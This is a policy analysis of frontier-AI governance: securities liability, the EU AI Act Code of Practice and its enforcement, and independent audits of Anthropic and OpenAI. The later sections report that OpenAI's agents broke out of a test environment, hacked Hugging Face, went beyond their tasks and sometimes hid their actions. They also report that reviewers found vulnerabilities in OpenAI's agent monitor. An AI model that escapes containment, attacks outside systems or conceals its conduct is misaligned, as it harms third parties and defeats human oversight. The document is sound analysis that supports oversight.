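However, securities law protects investors, not the people a model might harm. If a developer secretly skips a safeguard and earns more as a result, its shares may rise, leaving shareholders with no loss to recover. The law is most useful when a broken promise leads to a scandal or disaster that lowers the share price.

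Securities law also gives companies a reason to describe every danger and promise little. A sentence such as "we may change our safety policy at any time" lowers the risk of a suit. But a warning can mislead if it presents a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for repeating general warnings about security without disclosing a flaw it had already found.

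The warnings that protect Anthropic from investor lawsuits can help other plaintiffs. In its amended S-1, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, the four nonprofits quoted this warning in their complaint as a reason to stop the company.

### Vague promises, opinions and silence

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which is probably too general to support a claim by itself. Courts call such language puffery because nobody can measure whether it is true. An assurance of constant oversight is much more specific. Plaintiffs often argue that general statements were misleading when combined with specific ones, so a company can't always defend each sentence separately.

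Companies can also present a safety claim as an opinion. "We believe our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk" is hard to disprove if the executives sincerely believed it. But in a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The words "we believe" might not protect a company whose own testers had got around the safeguards the day before. Plaintiffs would still need internal documents to prove this, and they usually get those only after a judge allows the case to proceed.

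The bigger weakness is that a company can avoid liability for false assurances by giving fewer of them. After California's suit, a cautious lawyer would probably remove words such as "constant" from a description of monitoring. The new text might be more honest, but employees and trackers would have less to hold the company to.

Saying less about safety gives companies less protection under some of these laws. Nuisance, negligence and the ban on breaking into computers apply to what a company does, even if it says nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework whether or not it creates legal risk. Business customers may also insist on specific assurances before they give an AI agent access to their systems, and can put those assurances in a contract.

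The nuisance and unfairness claims in California's suit may matter more than the deception claim. If Bonta wins only on deception, OpenAI can comply by describing its testing more carefully. If he wins on the other claims, OpenAI would have to change the testing, and every developer that runs similar tests in California would have reason to do the same.

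## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to give a regulator their full safety frameworks and a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but companies use it to meet binding duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to meet those duties.

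### How a voluntary code attaches to a binding law

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the infrastructure they run on. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

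The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it probably covers many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools.

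The low threshold could cover too many models. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and also consider measures of capability, so that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could concentrate on the most advanced ones.

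The Code fills in details that Article 55 does not specify, such as how thorough an evaluation must be and how quickly a company must report an incident. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

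Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under *Article 55*, only harmonised European technical standards give a company a legal presumption that it complies. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

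Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, because the Commission would still have to find a breach of the AI Act. But a signatory that ignored part of the Code would have to explain how else it had met its legal duties.

### Who signed and who refused

In spring 2026 the Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

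xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but it called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta avoided the Code's specific promises, but it may have to explain more to the AI Office, which has no agreed checklist to compare Meta's conduct with. The three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are not on the list of signatories either.

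### What a signatory promises to do

A signatory training a model with systemic risk that it plans to sell in Europe first needs a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must describe when the company will test the model during development, which safeguards it will need at each level of risk, and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, so the regulator gets some warning and can later compare the forecast with what happened.

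The levels are called systemic risk tiers and work like capability thresholds. Every signatory must define them for four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people

Risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify why its tiers keep risk within that limit and add a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

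**A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.** Otherwise it must first add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This resembles the pause promises that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have loosened in their own policies. The Code has no exception for a company whose rivals are reckless, but a company could try to create one by how it defines acceptable risk. For example, it could count only the risk its model adds to that from models rivals have already released. The AI Office would have to decide whether that definition was good enough.

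Before release, the company must test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Testers have to push the model as hard as a relevant attacker would, and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company can already show to be safe. The company can also go without outside testing if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

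By the day of release, the company gives the AI Office a model report. The report contains a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and all the test results needed to understand the risks. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only flattering examples. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company has sent an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so customers may be using a model before any official has read about its risks.

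After release, the company keeps monitoring the model, and normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. If its model contributes to a serious incident, it has to send the AI Office a first report within:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights
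- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike the American state laws, the Code does not require proof of deception before a company has to report a cyberattack that hurt nobody.

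### Changing the framework

A signatory can rewrite its framework, but each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The signatory must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Stelling and colleagues found that without changelogs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

The new version must also still be state of the art. If a company replaced "we will apply safeguard X" with "we may consider safeguard X", a good explanation would satisfy the changelog rule, but the new wording might not meet the state-of-the-art requirement. SB 53 has no comparable minimum standard.

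At least once a year after release, and sooner if something goes seriously wrong, the company must assess whether its framework is adequate and list any failures to follow it. The Code does not require the company to send this list to the AI Office automatically, but officials can ask for it. The list could be the most useful document a regulator requests, because it would be the company's own account of the commitments it broke.

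Most of this information stays between the company and the regulator.

| Document | What the AI Office sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text, unless national security law requires redactions | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | The report and its updates | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
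| List of failures to follow the framework | Available on request | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |

Mistral signed the Code but had published no safety framework by July 2026. If it has a model with systemic risk, it should have given the AI Office a framework, but the public can't tell whether it did.

### What the Commission can do to a company

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It can use outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

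The Commission can then request changes under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company may offer its own commitments in talks with the Commission, which can make them legally binding. The company could then no longer drop a promised safeguard by publishing a new framework.

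The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be:

*3% × €10 billion = €300 million*

This is about 11 days of sales, compared with less than an hour for the maximum fine under SB 53. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million.

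For the hypothetical developer that skipped safeguard X, honesty was cheaper only if dishonesty would lose it more than $100 million. If its turnover were €10 billion, a fine of about a third of the EU maximum would be enough.

A maximum fine is far from certain. The Commission has to let the company respond to preliminary findings, show that it acted intentionally or negligently, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take the company's commitments under the Code into account. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company can also be fined for ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, which should be much easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard.

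### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments intended mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems. However, the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no omnibus amendments to the articles on information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines. Models already on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains.

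Before August, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office was already having such informal contact when the summer's break-ins became public. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were discussing the break-ins with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office.

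The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative" before August, but says it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

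The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

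In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were among the requests of 24 August. Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

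By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or an order to change a safeguard. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the AI Office has limited staff. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for that unit.

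### Whether the law covers tests inside a company

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The AI Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Lawyers who spoke about the investigation argue that this exclusion puts the companies' testing outside the Commission's authority.

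The exclusion for research before release applies most clearly to an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, it would be harder to describe the test as research before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can cover a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A break-in that exposed Europeans' data might count as affecting their rights, though nobody has tested this argument in court.

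The act's research exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". That limit probably doesn't help the Commission much, because the act defines such testing as deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a closed environment.

The Code clearly covers development. Signatories promise to manage risks before and after release, and the security measures it lists include isolated environments to stop models from escaping. But a voluntary code cannot give the Commission power over something the law excludes. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have violated their commitments under the Code without breaking the law.

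If the reporting duty did apply, OpenAI would have had five days to file a report after learning that its models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the company did so. It is also uncertain whether the Commission could fine anyone for conduct in July, before its powers began.

Even a broad exclusion would leave the AI Office some influence over testing. When a company releases a model in Europe, it has to explain how it developed the model and why the risks are acceptable, and an earlier escape would be relevant to both. The AI Office could therefore ask about the escape afterwards, but it could not use this requirement to stop a dangerous test while it was running.

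### Whether the Code has changed conduct

xAI published its overdue framework on 20 August 2025, about three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. The Code explains this timing better than the Midas Project's complaint in May does. In June 2026, less than two months before enforcement began, xAI published the version that covers large-scale manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind had added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code.

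The timing and content of these changes fit the Code, but this does not prove that the Code caused them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the Code's measures, which shows where they match but not why. Google DeepMind had studied manipulation for years and might have added the threshold without the Code.

The Code's influence on how people write frameworks is easier to establish. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. The Code also goes beyond what companies had written for themselves. For example, it recommends an executive who oversees risk without also running research or products. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on whether they provided for a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was zero.

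Some signatories' best-known policies still don't cover all four risks that the Code requires them to address. Anthropic's has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none for manipulation. The companies may have defined these thresholds in other documents they gave the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell whether the Code has had a large effect or almost none.

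No developer is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model in Europe because of the Code. Companies have kept AI products out of the EU for other reasons. In 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features there, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, in a dispute mainly about data protection. Both decisions came before the Code was final, so they are weak evidence about how it affects Europeans' access to AI products.

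### Objections from industry and civil society

More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in July 2025 to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. Mistral later signed the Code. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said the final Code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

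The cost objection is strongest for small companies whose models pass 10²⁵ operations without being especially dangerous. The Code lets these companies write less detailed reports, and a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. For a frontier developer, a few more weeks of testing and a longer report cost little compared with training the model. A delayed release could cost much more, but a company should delay if its tests reveal an unacceptable risk.

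Companies have a stronger argument when they object that the Code is vague. Much of it depends on words such as "appropriate", and it defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. A company can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy the AI Office, and what satisfies it this year may not be enough next year. But this also means that when one developer or researcher finds a better safeguard, others may have to catch up, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals lets standards fall when a competitor behaves badly. The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of risk tiers and evaluations that it considers adequate.

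Civil society groups objected that companies had weakened the Code during drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained in 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafters through their own workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions such workshops. It contains 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has 10, partly because the drafters merged several commitments while keeping much of their content. But some promises became weaker. Protection from retaliation was a separate commitment in the draft, and in the final Code it is only an example of a healthy risk culture.

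The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, objected that the AI Office would receive crucial information only once a model was on the market. Requiring the model report two weeks before release would give officials time to ask questions, and would add little burden for a company that had finished its assessment by then.

Secrecy has a stronger justification, because companies can tell a regulator about security weaknesses that they could never safely publish, and the AI Office can act on what it reads. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act lets the Commission share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could learn from reports that US state laws don't require. But companies need to publish even a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, which gives them an excuse to publish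 nothing. An unconditional duty to publish the summary, without the sensitive details, would let trackers and employees compare a company's public promises with its conduct.

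## Outside reviewers and auditors with access inside the company

The EU's AI Office mostly relies on documents that developers write themselves. A reviewer who works inside a company can compare those documents with the records they are based on, question the staff who ran the tests, and see results from unreleased models.

A company's internal results can change a conclusion drawn from its public ones. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into an index to track how fast they are improving. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the argument that Anthropic had made one jump but otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models weakens that argument and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times, and no scorecard or tracker had those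 figures.

A review's value depends on its terms, and so far the company under review has set most of them. It picks the reviewer, agrees on the questions, and decides how long the visit lasts, which staff and data the reviewer can see, and what the public may read afterwards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can take the choice of reviewer away from management by requesting an outside review, but it had not done so for the company's August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

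A company's veto over publication weakens even a favourable review, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a critical one. METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact their text or block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

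Anthropic offered better terms in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its results. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto, though it can still require redactions.

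### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought this was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

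The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in that version was just under two, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

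The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress in one. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below that threshold, while its own staff thought the company might already have crossed it.

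METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and the company's forecasts. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and narrow the review while it was under way. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question, so it is unclear whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic.

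METR published its findings on 5 November. It compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that the company's models were now probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark index alone gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

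The public can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. In a post reported by AP (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason for them is plausible, since a guide to faster AI research could worsen the race that Anthropic says it fears. But without that evidence, readers have to trust the estimate of "about twice" largely on METR's reputation.

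METR separately reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether the review changed Anthropic's position

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in its share-offering documents that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. Anthropic had also seen the findings before the public did, because it had to redact them. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

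But METR probably told Anthropic little it did not already know. Anthropic had supplied the data and had already conceded the main point in its private August report, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also said it based its announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

The share offering could instead explain the admission, because Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted it in the documents whatever METR found. Both could also have contributed, since an omission looks worse to a court once an independent group has published the missing fact. On this evidence, METR's review more likely affected what Anthropic was willing to say in public, and when, than what it believed.

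METR's figures could not have settled the question by themselves. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for:

*1 + (0.8 × 1) = 1.8*

Someone who counts only AI's contribution could put Anthropic just below a twofold acceleration, even if METR's main estimate is right. Anthropic's policy also compares progress with 2018–2024, while METR compared it with a later period. Anthropic still decided how to interpret its own threshold, even though METR could measure the acceleration.

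### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited reviewers in to examine how its models had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms, which the reviewers agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out related behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

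The reviewers had seven questions to answer, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded from their review how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. So the reviewers could describe what the models did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had kept the promises in its Preparedness Framework.

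The table compares the terms with those of METR's study of research speed at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI was speeding up research | How the models behaved during one incident |
| Time and staff | Eleven weeks, equivalent to about 2.5 people full time | Six days on site, three people |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
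| Evidence | Internal metrics, benchmark scores, about 15 interviews | About 1,300 records of agents' work, messages between agents, talks with nine researchers |
| No access to | Unreleased models (METR did not ask to use them) | The main model involved, or direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Redactions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Some details, but nothing else important beyond those the report notes |

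OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the reviewers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them about 1,000 more records. The reviewers concluded that the models had cooperated extensively in the attack, had often recognised that it went beyond their tasks, and had sometimes tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI allowed them to publish these findings even though they were unwelcome to the company.

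Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on AI agents to analyse most of the material because there was far too much to read in six days. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. With more time, people or another company's model could have checked more of the results.

OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the reviewers' 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's account in advance and had no mandate to confirm it. A reader who had heard only of an "independent investigation" could easily have assumed that outsiders had approved the company's response. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of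 imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for openness. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States, and wanted legislators to require it if companies refused.

METR has also called for outsiders to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies have granted some of this access before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

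A separate exercise, which METR described in October, covered some of what OpenAI had excluded. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. If OpenAI is right, this is the clearest case of an inside review improving a safeguard.

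### From invitation to duty

All these reviews depended on the company's consent. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators, he cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them.

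From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they will no longer be able to choose whether to let a reviewer in. Companies should also find it harder to avoid awkward subjects, because Illinois requires a framework that covers ten topics.

An audit could raise the chance of catching a broken promise considerably. The hypothetical developer that saved $20 million a year by skipping safeguard X faced a 50% chance that outsiders would find out, and then a 40% chance of a ruling against it. If an auditor who checked the company's logs raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of being found in breach would be:

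*0.9 × 0.4 = 36%*

The loss needed to deter the developer would then fall from $100 million to about $56 million ($20 million / 0.36). That is still far above Illinois's maximum fine, so most of the deterrent would have to come from customers, employees and investors, who can respond to an audit only if they learn its results.

California legislators have proposed two other approaches. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers who volunteer have dealt adequately with their models' risks. An early version would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This protection would give companies a reason to volunteer, but it could also make it harder for victims to win compensation if the certifier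 was careless.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to enrol in a public state register before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A register helps clients and officials identify an auditor, but it doesn't show that the auditor can judge a frontier model. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 would by itself make an unwilling developer admit an auditor, since SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 cover only audits that state law requires, and SB 53 does not require any.

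### What an auditor would test against

Financial auditors use accounting standards, which define what correct accounts look like, and auditing standards, which define how to check them. AI has the beginnings of auditing standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) names AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. An auditor could use it to insist on better terms than the reviewers had at OpenAI.

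No agreed equivalent of accounting standards defines how dangerous a model may be or how well a safeguard must work. In Illinois, the obvious standard for auditors to use is the developer's own framework. If the framework states that the company "will apply safeguard X before release", an auditor can check whether X was running on the release date, but if the company only "may consider" X, it can pass without it. An annual audit could therefore give companies another reason to write vaguely, unless auditors also report which commitments are too vague to test.

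SB 813 would leave the missing standard to the verification organisations, each of which would propose its own way of judging risk when it applied for approval. They could then try different methods while the science is young. But a developer could choose the most lenient organisation, so much would depend on whether officials were willing to reject weak plans and withdraw approval. The baseline safety standards that California's advisers recommended in November 2026 would give every auditor the same minimum to test against, if legislators adopt them.

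### Objections to relying on auditors

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants face stricter rules, and that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. During the study of research speed, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. That is better than not disclosing it, but a rule against such talks during a review would be easy to write.

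Money is less of a problem for METR than for most auditors. It takes no payment from the companies it reviews, and it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it depends on those companies for access. Wijk and colleagues admit that fear of deterring other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to accept outside review would ease that pressure, because a company could not respond to a harsh report by refusing all future reviews.

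A company that chooses its own auditor could still pick a more lenient one. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, yet one of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business partnership with Anthropic. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides the best evidence that this kind of tie matters. It describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully,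 and the plants then polluted less. Illinois or California could copy most of this design, although random assignment works only if there are enough auditors.

There are currently very few outside reviewers and auditors with access inside AI companies. METR spent nearly 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) on one question, the speed of research, at one company. At that rate, examining ten topics at five developers would take almost 1,400 person-weeks, or about 30 people working for a year. Many topics are easier to examine, and ordinary audit firms could check whether a company held a required meeting or published a document on time. The shortage is worst for the hardest judgments, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the people who can make those judgments are also the ones developers most want to hire.

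Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises with its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, but they then depend on the company to keep the equipment working and the data available.

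Heavy redaction also protects secrets, but it prevents the public from checking the result. A regulator could read the full version, as the EU's AI Office can with model reports. In Anthropic's case, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence METR could not publish. Elected officials could then test METR's judgment without revealing the details to rival developers, provided the officials kept those details confidential.

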